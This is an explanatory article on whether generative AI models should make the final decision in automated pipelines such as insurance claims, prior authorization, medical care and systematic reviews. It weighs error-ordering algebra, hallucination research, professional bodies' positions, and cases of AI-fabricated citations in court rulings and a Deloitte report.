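# Whether generative models should make final decisions in automated pipelines without human review

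## What it means for a model to make the final decision

An automated pipeline is a series of software steps, each of which works on the output of the one before. Insurers use pipelines to settle claims, employers use them to screen job applicants, and hospitals use them to ask insurers for permission to treat patients. Generative models, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) that writes new text, can now take the last step in a pipeline as well as the earlier ones. An insurer can therefore pay or refuse a claim without anybody reading it. People disagree about whether organisations should allow this, and they often mean different things by "final", "decision" and "review".

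### One claim in four steps

In an invented example, a pipe bursts above a kitchen and brings down the ceiling. The homeowner sends the insurer a claim form, some photographs and an invoice on which the plumber has written "burst joint, no sign of earlier leak". The policy covers sudden bursts but excludes slow leaks.

The pipeline's first step extracts the date, cause and cost. The second compares these facts with the terms of the policy. The third drafts a letter and a payment instruction. The fourth decides, by sending the letter and releasing or withholding the money. A final decision is an output that takes effect on a person or a system unless someone later reverses it, and only the fourth step produces one.

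Suppose the extraction step drops three words and records the cause as "earlier leak". The analysis step applies the exclusion, correctly given what it received, and the drafting step turns the result into a polite refusal. This is error propagation, in which later steps build on an earlier step's error. The mistake has also become harder to see, because the record, the analysis and the letter all agree.

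A downstream check is any test, by a person or software, that comes after the step where the error occurred. The deciding step can serve as one if it opens the invoice again. If it reads only the draft, it will find nothing wrong, and the refusal will go out with an escaped error, one still present when the decision takes effect.

How much a step helps depends on its correction rate (c), the probability that it corrects an error it receives, and its new-error rate (n), the probability that it spoils a correct input. Suppose 1,000 claims reach the last step and 100 of them already contain an error. With c = 0.6 and n = 0.02, the step corrects 60 of the bad claims and spoils 18 of the 900 good ones, leaving 58 wrong decisions instead of 100. If n is 0.10 instead, the step spoils 90 good claims and leaves 130 wrong decisions, more than there would be without it. A checker also helps less when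 it and the earlier step tend to make errors on the same cases, such as when two models misread the same plumber's handwriting.

### Scores, new text and hallucination

Older decision software is mostly predictive. *No AI Without PI!* (2025), a paper on the analysis of business processes, describes predictive AI as using many examples to learn a function from inputs to outputs. Such a system takes in the details of a claim and returns a label or a score, perhaps a 0.83 probability of fraud. The paper explains generative AI through the task of guessing the next word. If a phrase occurs 100 times in a body of text and "wheel" follows it 20 times, the probability of "wheel" is 0.2. A large language model repeatedly makes a far more elaborate version of that guess until it has produced a whole document. The two kinds overlap, since a generative model can also write out a score.

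At the last step of a pipeline, a model's ability to generate content can correct errors or introduce them. A fraud score does not correct a bad record. A generative model with access to the invoice can detect the mismatch and write a corrected record, but it can also write down a cause that nobody reported. *Optimal Integration* (Zhong, 2025), a theoretical study of decisions that pass through several layers, finds that generative ability makes AI more likely to serve as the final decision maker, at the risk of hallucination.

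Hallucination is fluent model output that is false or that its source does not support. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, traces it to next-word prediction and argues that internal filters and web search reduce it but do not eliminate it. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes factuality hallucinations from faithfulness hallucinations. In a factuality hallucination, the output conflicts with real-world facts, as when a refusal letter cites an insurance regulation that does not exist. In a faithfulness hallucination, the output conflicts with its source, as when a model summarizes a news article about the US drug regulator approving an Ebola vaccine and writes that the regulator rejected it. Checking for faithfulness hallucinations requires only the source, while checking for factuality hallucinations requires outside knowledge.

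A model's decision can be wrong even when the model has not hallucinated. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) give a model a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and ask where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher on summarisation might count this as a hallucination, while a researcher on general question answering might not. Liu and colleagues therefore ask anyone who uses the word to specify beforehand what counts as true, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. An output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard. If an insurer specifies that the claim file always takes precedence, a model that copies a wrong date from the claim form has not hallucinated, but the decision is still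 wrong.

The earlier a hallucination occurs in a pipeline, the more steps remain that could stop it. Shao mentions OpenAI's Whisper, a transcription system that made up content in records of medical conversations. In a pipeline, transcription would be the first step, so later steps could still catch the error. Shao also mentions Air Canada's chatbot, which misled a customer about bereavement fares. Its answer went straight to the customer, and the matter ended in a legal ruling.

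### Where people can stand

Human involvement is usually called "human in the loop", a phrase that comes from several fields. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), in aviation the human is there to prevent harm, in autonomous weapons to authorise the consequential act, and in machine learning to supply feedback that trains the next model. For a pipeline that decides cases, it helps to distinguish four forms of involvement.

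| Form | What the person does | Can it change this decision before it takes effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each case | Signs off every output | Yes |
| Review of flagged cases | Examines the cases that a rule or the model picks out | Yes, for those cases only |
| Sampled audit | Examines some finished cases afterwards | No, it changes later decisions |
| Appeal | Reconsiders a case because the person affected objects | No, it can only reverse the decision |

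Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a good test for telling such arrangements apart, which is what happens if the person does nothing. If the process requires approval, the output is not released, but if the person only has a period in which to veto, it goes out anyway. Baum and Laux also separate interventions by whether they can come before the output takes effect, however long the delay. An insurer that holds a day's letters overnight for a person to read still has a check on those letters, while a weekly log review can only change how the system treats later claimants.

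From here on, "human review" means that a person with the time, information and authority to change an output examines it before it takes effect. In a pipeline without human review, nobody approves individual cases or reviews flagged ones, but people can still audit samples and hear appeals. If a pipeline flags some cases for people to review, only the rest run without human review.

The definition excludes much of what is called review. Baum and Laux argue that a person who clicks "approve" on every case without judging any provides no oversight, even if no case can proceed without that click. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that case-by-case approval turns into this rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Part of the cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The American Medical Association (AMA) cites a ProPublica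 investigation of the insurer Cigna, whose doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 in a process that used AI, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Having a model flag its own low-confidence cases for human review works only if its reported confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model's answers are right. Strydom (2026), who writes for a New Zealand consultancy on employment law and AI, objects in *When AI Screens People Out, It Is Making a Decision* that this design lets the supervised system determine when supervision begins. Strydom would instead use fixed triggers, such as any mention of a dismissal or a deadline, to send cases to a person.

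An appeal helps only the people who file one. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that patients and doctors contest only a small fraction of US health insurers' denials, although one study of Medicare Advantage, privately run public health coverage mainly for older Americans, found that nearly 82% of appeals succeeded. In a letter to UnitedHealthcare, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley of the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) cite federal inspectors' finding that the company reversed 99.7% of the denials of nursing-facility admission that patients or their providers appealed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so these figures do not give the error rate for all denials, but they suggest that many wrong denials stand because nobody appeals them.

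### The formal last step and the actual one

Those denials came from companies that say people make them, and US health insurance shows how far the official last step can be from the point where a case is settled. Insurers require prior authorization for many treatments, which means they must agree before the patient receives care. Software now handles much of this work. In a 2024 survey of large health insurers that Mello and colleagues cite, 37% reported using AI for prior authorization. *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (Kansas Legislative Research Department, 2026) gives a broader figure from the state regulators' survey, in which 68% of companies selling individual major medical insurance were using or exploring AI or machine learning for prior authorization approvals. *Humana, Ochsner partner on AI prior authorization pilot* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reported that in December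 2026 the insurer Humana was piloting a system that largely automates the requests.

Insurers say this software does not refuse care. UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, Tim Noel, told Quartz (2026) that the company does not use AI to make denial decisions. Optum (2026), which belongs to the same parent group, sells insurers a tool that allows "fully automated approvals" and "does not auto-deny cases". Most buyers are starting with AI organising the file and a human reviewer making the determination, according to Becker's *Optum rolls out AI-powered prior authorization tools for payers, providers*. The industry's two main associations, AHIP and BCBSA, make the general promise under the heading "AI Limited to Approvals". In their *Prior Authorization Industry Initiative* (2026), dozens of insurers commit to have a licensed clinician review every denial based on medical necessity and to give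 at least 80% of approvals in real time by 2027, which leaves little time for a person to review those approvals.

Healthcare Brew (2025) reports that providers dispute this account and believe plans do use AI for denials. Even if the insurers' description is entirely true, the software has two possible outputs, "approve" and "send to a clinician". When it approves a request, it makes the final decision, because no one looks at the request again. When it sends a request on, a clinician formally decides, but every denial comes from the requests the software selected. Stacie Sutter of Ensemble Health Partners likewise argues in TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex* that "technology determines which cases enter the denial risk pathway". Ensemble handles billing for hospitals and doctors, so Sutter has an interest in the dispute, though her point follows from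 the insurers' own account.

Software can also shape what the clinician sees. Mello and colleagues worry that when AI assembles the evidence and writes the summary, the reviewer starts with an idea of the right answer. They want insurers to attest that no AI tool has curated the file or recommended a denial before a medical professional assesses a complex request. The Senate subcommittee documented ways insurers may have pressed their staff to follow machine-generated recommendations, even though each company insisted that human reviewers made all final denials.

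Screening works the same way with the outcomes reversed. Strydom describes an intake assistant that applies a law firm's criteria for accepting clients. It tells a caller who lost a job 80 days ago that the case is "not a fit", and ten days later the 90-day limit for raising most grievances in New Zealand runs out without a lawyer having seen the case. Lawyers can catch mistakes among the enquiries the assistant accepts, but nobody reviews the ones it rejects. Similarly, a manager who signs off a shortlist of job applicants sees only those who passed the screening. Strydom accepts that firms cannot review everything and recommends auditing a sample weighted toward rejections.

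The decisions that no person sees are approvals in the insurers' system, where a mistake mostly costs the insurer money, and refusals in the intake system, where a mistake harms the caller. In both systems, the final decision is made wherever a branch of the pipeline ends without a later check, whatever the organisation calls that step. Aghion and Tirole's "Formal and real authority in organizations" (1997), which Zhong cites, draws a similar distinction in human organisations between the right to decide and effective control over the decision. Courts have also had to consider which step counts as the decision, and Baum and Laux note an EU ruling that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision.

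There are three main positions on who should hold effective control. Some people would give the model the final decision, arguing that a good enough generative model removes more errors than it adds, and that human decision-makers are costly and make mistakes too. Others want a person to examine the case before the decision takes effect, because nothing later in the pipeline can catch a hallucination at the final step. The AMA asks insurers to do this before any denial of care. A third group would let the model decide some cases alone and send the rest to people. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of research on running AI systems, finds a need for "selective human oversight", which is close to this third approach.

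## The case for letting the model decide last

The main theoretical argument for letting a model decide last comes from Hongda Zhong, an economist at the University of Texas at Dallas. In *Optimal Integration*, Zhong shows that the layers of a decision should be ordered by their ability to correct errors divided by their tendency to introduce them. Layers with a higher ratio should come later, whether they are people or machines. The rule also applies to loan screening and tenure review.

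The question of whether a human or a machine should make the final decision is older than generative AI. *Optimal Integration* cites a comparison of flight controls at Airbus and Boeing. Airbus's computers normally stop a pilot from exceeding the aircraft's limits, while a Boeing pilot can push past them.

### The ordering rule

The algebra here follows from Zhong's set-up. Let e be the share of cases that already contain an error when they reach a step. The step fails to correct some of these, which leaves e(1 − c), and it spoils some of the cases that arrived correct, which adds (1 − e)n. The error rate after the step is therefore

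e(1 − c) + (1 − e)n, or equivalently n + e(1 − c − n).

Now send the cases through two steps, A and then B. Step B receives whatever error rate A leaves, so the final rate is

n_B + [n_A + e(1 − c_A − n_A)](1 − c_B − n_B).

Swapping the letters gives the result for B and then A. Both results contain the same term in e, which disappears when one is subtracted from the other. The rest simplifies to

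(error of A then B) − (error of B then A) = c_A·n_B − c_B·n_A.

If the answer is negative, A followed by B leaves fewer errors, so B should go last. The answer is negative when c_B/n_B is greater than c_A/n_A, which is Zhong's rule. Since this rule doesn't include e, the best order is the same whether the pipeline's early steps get 2% or 40% of cases wrong.

The two products on the right also show why the rule works. The first reflects A's chance to correct errors that B introduces, which A gets only if it comes after B, and the second reflects the reverse. No later step can correct the errors that the last step introduces, so a step that introduces many should come early.

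Suppose 20% of an insurer's claims contain an error when they reach the last two steps, a person and a model. The person corrects half of the errors (c = 0.5) and spoils 2% of the correct claims (n = 0.02). The model corrects 80% of the errors (c = 0.8) and spoils 4% of the correct claims (n = 0.04). Although the model corrects more errors, its ratio c/n is 20 and the person's is 25, so the person should go last. With the model first, the error rate falls from 20% to 7.2%, and the person then brings it down to 5.5%. In the opposite order, the person brings it down to 11.6% and the model to 5.9%.

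Suppose the insurer then improves the model so that it spoils only 2% of correct claims. Its ratio rises to 40 and the best order reverses. Now the error rate is 4.1% with the model last and 4.7% with the person last.

| Arrangement | Error rate when the model's n is 0.04 | Error rate when the model's n is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 11.6% | 11.6% |
| Model alone | 7.2% | 5.6% |
| Model, then person | 5.5% | 4.7% |
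| Person, then model | 5.9% | 4.1% |

The model corrects errors equally well in both columns. Only the rate at which it introduces new errors changes, and the better order switches when that rate drops below 3.2%. A generative model often makes a correct claim wrong by hallucinating, so in this example the hallucination rate determines whether the model should go last.

The step that removes the most errors does not always belong last. In the first version of the example, the model cuts the error rate by 12.8 percentage points and the person by only 1.7, yet the person belongs at the end. Zhong finds that the final layer's role depends on keeping new errors low. An organisation that chooses its final decision maker by counting the mistakes each candidate catches could therefore choose the wrong one.

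Zhong also finds that people in an early layer should put in relatively little effort and concentrate on correcting errors, because later layers can repair some of their mistakes. People in a late layer should work harder and concentrate on not adding errors. A person who reads claims before the model decides can therefore read faster than one who signs off on the result.

### When a reviewer after the model helps

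Many vendors of medical AI sell systems in which a physician reviews every output, and they present this as the safe choice, according to Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026). The same algebra shows when such a reviewer helps. If the model's output has an error rate of e, the reviewer corrects a share ec of all cases and spoils a share (1 − e)n. Review lowers the error rate only if the first is larger, which means

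e/(1 − e) > n/c.

For the reviewer in the example, n/c is 0.04, so review helps only if the model gets more than about 3.8% of cases wrong. The reviewer would lower an error rate of 5.6% to 4.7%, but would raise an error rate of 2% to about 3%, because in every 1,000 cases they would correct 10 errors and introduce about 20. A second, equally good reviewer would raise it further, since each review moves the error rate toward 3.8%, whether it starts above or below that level.

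The threshold depends heavily on how the reviewer works. A more cautious reviewer, who overrules the model only when the invoice plainly contradicts it, might correct 30% of the errors and spoil 0.2% of the correct cases. That reviewer would be worth having until the model's error rate fell to about 0.7%. A reviewer who approves everything the model decides corrects no errors and spoils no correct cases.

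A pipeline can let the model decide last and still include people. In the second version of the example, the best arrangement has a person work before the model. Without that person, the error rate rises from 4.1% to 5.6%, or about 15 more wrong decisions per 1,000 claims. The insurer would avoid paying someone to read those 1,000 claims, or about 66 readings for each extra error. Zhong's result about order therefore supports removing the person only when the labour saved is worth more than the harm from the extra errors.

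All of these figures assume that a step's correction rate doesn't depend on where the error came from. That may be false, because the earlier steps may also run on language models, whose errors may be correlated with the deciding model's. Suppose the deciding model corrects only 30% of the errors from those steps but still corrects 80% of the person's. In the second version of the example, the model alone would then leave 15.6% of decisions wrong, compared with 9.1% if a person worked before it, so the person's work would prevent 65 errors per 1,000 claims instead of 15.

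People may instead find a model's fluent inventions harder to spot than other errors. In the first version of the example, suppose the person corrects only 20% of the errors that the model introduces. Putting the person last would then leave an error rate of 6.4%, and putting the model last would be better after all, at 5.9%. Convincing hallucinations make a model dangerous in the last position, but a reviewer who cannot detect them offers little protection. To apply Zhong's rule, an organisation needs to know how well its people and its model correct each other's errors, which separate accuracy scores do not measure.

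The formula also gives every error the same weight, so a $40 overpayment counts as much as a wrongly refused claim for a collapsed ceiling.

### The argument from medicine

In August 2026, JAMA published "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?", an essay that makes a similar argument about doctors. It is by Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health policy adviser; Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow at the University of Pennsylvania; the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla; and Khosla's son Neal, who runs the virtual clinic Curai Health. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they argue that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone at a task, having doctors correct its errors is likely to make care worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some, and perhaps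 many, medical workflows by 2030.

Emanuel told Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that doctors who correct an AI that is right 99.9% of the time can also introduce errors, and that the better the AI becomes, the more likely a doctor's change is to be a mistake. This restates the condition for a useful reviewer. With one error per 1,000 cases, a doctor who catches half of the errors must wrongly change fewer than about one in 2,000 correct cases for review to help. The person in the insurance example, who wrongly changes one in 50, would increase the number of wrong decisions per 1,000 from one to about 20.

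The essay gives two reasons to expect doctors to be poor reviewers. One is algorithm aversion, the tendency to override algorithmic advice even after being told it is more accurate. About 75% of studies find it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. The other is deskilling, the loss of proficiency that comes from relying on a machine. Researchers have already observed it in endoscopists who use AI during colonoscopies. In the algebra, algorithm aversion raises a reviewer's n and deskilling lowers c.

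The authors say that AI now matches or beats doctors at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing some chronic diseases. Much of their evidence compares a model working alone with doctors working alone:

- Physicians rated Google's medical chatbot AMIE against primary care doctors in 159 simulated consultations. They rated it favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint in 97% of cases, compared with 50% for the doctors. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) adds that AMIE prescribed appropriate treatment in 90% of cases and the doctors in 37%.
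- OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Twenty internists who worked on 302 of those cases did so 15.9% of the time.
- A Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis in 56 difficult cases about four times as often as physicians, and spent $2,396 per case on tests, compared with the physicians' $2,963. The physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which doctors in a clinic can consult.
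- In a 2023 randomised trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days. Patients whose physicians adjusted it took more than 56 days.

These results suggest that a model can have a lower error rate than a doctor, but they are weak evidence about who should decide last, because no one in those studies reviewed anyone else's work. For more direct evidence, the essay relies on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on combining people with AI, and on a study in which GPT-4 alone had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 92%, while physicians using GPT-4 had a median of 76%. It also cites a study of 461 real patient visits in which an AI system from Cedars-Sinai, a hospital group in Los Angeles, questioned patients in an online chat and then recommended treatment. Physicians saw the same patients and had access to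 the AI's recommendations. The AI's recommendations were optimal in 77.1% of cases and the physicians' in 67.1%, according to Physicians Practice.

The study of real visits is the best evidence in the essay, but it does not fit the reviewer condition neatly. If anything less than optimal counts as an error, the AI's error rate was 22.9%. At that rate even a mediocre reviewer should help, and the person in the insurance example would have cut it to about 13%. The physicians' error rate was 32.9%, so they must have replaced optimal recommendations with worse ones in at least 13% of the cases the AI got right, or in about 28% if they also corrected half of its errors. Those rates are very high for someone reviewing a finished recommendation, and they make more sense if the physicians were largely forming their own opinions with the AI's advice available. The study is therefore evidence against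 having a doctor start from scratch after the model, but it is weaker evidence about a reviewer who changes only clear mistakes.

In an exchange in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), the physician Robert Wachter accepts much of the essay. He agrees that AI will often outperform doctors when given a curated set of facts, and that doctors who intervene may sometimes get in the way. The dispute is partly about where those facts come from. Wachter points to an Oxford study in which AI did much worse at diagnosis when laypeople prompted it than when researchers gave it written case descriptions, because patients usually do not know which details matter.

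Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the laypeople in that study were passing on somebody else's case, whereas the AI in the 461 visits gathered its facts directly from patients. They argue that a real patient would not have described the worst headache of their life as only a "bad headache", as one participant did when relaying such a case. In a pipeline, that understatement would be an early error, and the model making the final decision could correct it only by going back to the patient. Emanuel and Baker-Butler are probably right that the Oxford set-up differs from autonomous care, but it resembles a pipeline in which one step summarises a case for the next. It is therefore more relevant to automated claims processing than to a patient talking to a chatbot.

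They also argue that keeping a doctor in the loop causes deaths. They compare it to letting people drive cars with automatic safety features, which they say would kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless cars would. Doctors already misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year, they write, and 15% to 35% of older people living outside institutions receive drugs that specialist guidelines consider inappropriate for their age. These figures show that the alternative to AI is far from safe, but not how often a doctor would override a correct AI recommendation.

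The essay acknowledges that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases, that a few recent studies found doctors matching or beating AI, including on cases with atypical features, and that language models can still behave unpredictably in adversarial tests. The authors make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians and the two work best together. They also accept that surgery and childbirth still need people. Emanuel told Southwick that nobody has yet settled who is liable for an AI's mistakes or how to pay for its care.

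Critics focus on what the studies measured. The cardiologist Eric Topol, whom Southwick quotes, says the claim that AI may outperform doctors "remains unproven" because the studies did not take place in real-world medicine. That is true of most of the studies, although the 461 visits were real. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, argues that better performance on a measurable task does not always mean better care. In a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, an AI system improved clinicians' records of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on how often treatment failed. This shows that an error rate calculated from records can fall while patients do no better. The AI in that trial was advising clinicians, so the result does not count directly against AI working alone.

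In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, doubts that performing a diagnostic test is "the practice of medicine." He also asks whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room.

Two of the four authors stand to gain if the essay persuades people. Vinod Khosla has investments in OpenAI, whose models produced two of the results above, and in Curai Health. Neal Khosla wrote on X that Curai's founding mission was to prove that AI could outperform humans at medicine's core cognitive work. Other people carried out the cited studies, so these interests don't make the findings wrong, but they are a reason to examine the choice of studies. epocrates notes that the authors dismissed a meta-analysis of 83 studies, which found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of those studies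 used older versions of ChatGPT. The objection is reasonable because newer models are much better, but it applies equally to the GPT-4 study that the authors rely on, which probably understates what current models can do alone.

### A pipeline that reviews research

Medicine also has an example much closer to a complete pipeline, the systematic review, which combines the results of all the research on a question, such as whether a drug works. Researchers search for studies, screen out the irrelevant ones, extract data from the rest, judge how far flaws in each study could have biased its results, and analyse what remains. Many reviews take over a year, and accelerated reviews early in the Covid-19 pandemic were often out of date by the time they appeared, according to The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool*. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, a leading publisher of such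 reviews, told the magazine that the current way of doing them is "not sustainable".

Cao (2025), in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, introduced otto-SR, a system that uses language models to support and automate systematic reviews from the first search to the analysis. UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a librarian's guide, reports that the system uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini for data extraction. In the revised version of the paper, the team tested three steps separately and then applied the system to entire reviews.

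The screening test covered 32,357 citations from five published reviews, and the team treated the original reviewers' final decisions as correct. Otto-SR kept 96.7% of the relevant studies, while graduate-level human researchers kept 81.7%. It correctly rejected 97.9% of the irrelevant studies, compared with 98.1% for the humans, so it let through at most about 65 more. That is a good trade for an early step, because a later step can remove an irrelevant study, but a relevant study that screening rejects never reaches the analysis.

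For data extraction, the team checked 4,495 data points from 495 studies against answers settled by adjudicators who did not know which source each came from. Otto-SR was right 93.1% of the time and the human researchers 79.7%. Otto-SR got 6.9% of values wrong, so under the reviewer condition, a person who caught half of those errors would improve the output only if they spoiled fewer than about 3.7% of the correct values. A researcher extracting data unaided gets about 20% wrong, but checking a value against the paper may well be easier than finding it.

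In the third test, otto-SR assessed the risk of bias in 345 studies. Its agreement with the adjudicated judgments, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.98 and 0.95 on two standard checklists and 0.74 on a third. The team did not compare otto-SR with human researchers on this step.

Finally, the team had otto-SR reproduce and update the main analyses from an issue of Cochrane reviews, 12 reviews with 146,276 citations in total. The system wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review and found 114 eligible studies, while the original authors had found 64. Because this was also an update, some of the additional studies may have appeared after the original searches. In the new analyses, the results of two reviews became statistically significant and those of a third lost significance. A conference abstract, also titled *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, reports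 that the work took two days, compared with roughly 12 work-years by traditional methods, and describes the performance as "superhuman".

In this final test, however, two people reviewed every discrepancy, and the team calculated the changed results from screening and extraction outputs that two people had verified, so otto-SR did not make the final decisions. The accuracy figures for screening and extraction are good evidence that a model can do those steps better than researchers can, but the changed Cochrane results are evidence for a pipeline in which the model does most of the work and people check it before anything takes effect. Counts of the errors the human reviewers corrected and introduced would show whether otto-SR could have finished the reviews alone.

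Outsiders have had little opportunity to find out. According to UBC Wiki, otto-SR had not been publicly released as of 2026, and the librarian who wrote the entry could not assess it without access. Cochrane has compared it with competitors on paper. According to Cochrane staff slides hosted by the National Academies, a call for proposals drew applications for 48 tools. Otto-SR made the shortlist of nine and scored 7 out of 10 for alignment with RAISE, an initiative on responsible AI in evidence synthesis, but Cochrane's AI methods group ranked Laser AI and Nested Knowledge highest.

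Cochrane's editor-in-chief is more sceptical about such tools in general. In Nature's *Why AI can't be trusted to write scientific reviews*, the editor calls current tools "far from ready for mainstream adoption" and says human experts need to verify their output because models hallucinate. Private companies develop most of the tools, which is a problem because reviews of drugs and medical devices have to be independent of industry. A closed system might also favour trials with good results for one manufacturer without anyone being able to tell.

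The editor also reports that each review has so far taken longer with current tools than by hand, which is hard to reconcile with 12 reviews in two days. The two accounts may concern different software, since the editor does not mention otto-SR. The difference may also arise because the editor includes the long period of training that both the tool and its operator need before the results are reliable.

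## The case for keeping a person as the last check

Cochrane's editor wants human experts to verify what a model produces. Several professional bodies in medicine and research have made this their policy, though they disagree about how much a model may do by itself.

### What the professional bodies ask for

At its 2026 annual meeting, the AMA took the position that AI should be an "assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker". It opposes replacing physician review with autonomous or semiautonomous AI when insurers decide what to cover. The association's earlier request was about denials. Read literally, the new position also applies to approvals, including the instant ones that insurers have promised.

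The AMA's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* states the aim that "a physician makes a final call". In the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, a committee chair wants a physician to be "actively engaged" in any clinical decision. Cigna's doctors met the first standard but not the second, because they spent 1.2 seconds per denial.

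The American College of Physicians (ACP), which has 163,000 members in internal medicine and related fields, would give AI slightly more autonomy. ACP (2026) wants doctors to use AI in ways that "preserve physician judgment". According to epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026), the college would still allow autonomous AI in rare cases, for simple, low-risk decisions, as long as a clinician can step in. Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026) reports the college's view that AI cannot be accountable to patients or appreciate what a patient values over time.

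ACP also worries about deskilling, because patients are harmed when an automated system makes an error that the physician can no longer catch. ACP treats this risk as a reason to keep doctors in practice, while the JAMA essay treats it as a reason to remove the doctor. They disagree about whether the skill is worth the effort of maintaining it.

*Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis across Cochrane* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) sets out the joint position of Cochrane and three other organisations that support systematic reviews. Under this position, researchers remain "ultimately responsible" for their reviews and should use AI "with human oversight", partly because models can fabricate results. They must justify each tool with evidence that it works well enough for their review, and report any use of AI to make or suggest a judgement.

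The joint position does not explicitly require a person to check every output, so a team that had thoroughly validated a tool could perhaps let it screen studies alone. Flemyng and colleagues also concede that when one person screens abstracts alone, as often happens in rapid reviews, the estimated risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study is 13%, and they suggest AI as a second reviewer.

### Nothing comes after the last step

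The main argument for keeping a person as the last check is that a mistake at the final step of a pipeline takes effect at once, while later steps can still catch an earlier error. Generative models hallucinate, so an organisation should not use them for the final step, where a hallucination does the most harm.

Suppose the first step in the burst-pipe claim wrongly records an earlier leak, and two later steps each correct 60% of the errors they receive. The chance that both miss it is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the last step makes the same error, the homeowner gets a wrong refusal every time. The error is therefore about six times as likely to take effect at the last step as at the first.

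The usual reply is that this calculation applies to any final checker, human or model. Every time a tired claims handler misreads the invoice at the last step, that also causes a wrong refusal. The argument therefore favours a person only if the person does better than the model under Zhong's rule.

Defenders of human review can also argue that as a model improves, its remaining errors may last longer. Li, Yi and Chen (2026), in *Accuracy paradox*, argue that as a system becomes more accurate, its users trust it more blindly and the checks around it weaken. A rare false statement could then go uncorrected for months because nobody expects one. Their argument is conceptual and legal rather than experimental, and it also counts against relying on human reviewers, who are users too. A Financial Times column, reprinted in The Straits Times as *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over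 AI*, goes further and warns that an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than clearly having none.

Decisions also vary in how final they are. A court can withdraw an order and an insurer can pay a claim late, so the harm from an error depends on how long it stands and whether reversing the decision undoes the damage.

### Two court orders and a government report

On 20 July 2025, Henry Wingate, a federal district judge in southern Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, the order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties, misquoted the state law and referred to four people who do not appear in the case. The state's lawyers pointed out the errors, and the court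 replaced the order after three days.

Wingate (2025) later explained that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help with drafting, and that chambers had posted an early draft without the usual review. The judge called the root cause "a lapse in human oversight".

Three weeks before that order, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued a decision in a securities case involving the drug company CorMedix. It contained inaccurate quotations attributed to the defendants, quotations that do not appear in the cited rulings, and claims that courts had denied motions to dismiss when they had granted them. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against a chambers policy that staff had until then received only verbally. Here too, an early draft went out before review. The decision stood for about three weeks, until the defendants' lawyers wrote to the court.

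Both judges had signed the rulings, according to The Washington Times (2025). Supporters of human review see the two cases as examples of what happens without it. Opponents can answer that both courts released fabricated material even though a person was already the last check and signed the rulings. Neither letter shows that the usual review would have caught the errors.

Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft independently, and staff attach a printed copy of each cited case. The printed copies may matter more than the second clerk, because a reader needs the source to check a quotation.

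The third document came from Deloitte. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had commissioned the firm to review the system behind its automated welfare penalties, under a contract worth about A$440,000. The 237-page report, published in July 2025, contained an invented quotation from a federal judge and references to nonexistent research, according to the Associated Press (2025). Chris Rudge, who researches welfare law at Sydney University, became suspicious because the report credited another professor there with a book Rudge had never heard of.

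According to letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, Deloitte used generative AI to summarise a court case "for formatting purposes" and to complete and format citations, and it accepted that the tools had likely contributed to the errors. The firm corrected the documents and stood by its findings and recommendations. It also refunded more than A$97,000, CFO Dive reports.

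Deloitte had vouched for the report in a formal Statement of Assurance. The department blacked out individuals' names in the letters, and the letters do not identify anyone who had checked the citations. The errors seem to have entered during publishing tasks, which an organisation may think too minor to review. This supports the argument about position, because a model doing a small job near the end of the process can still put a false statement into the finished document.

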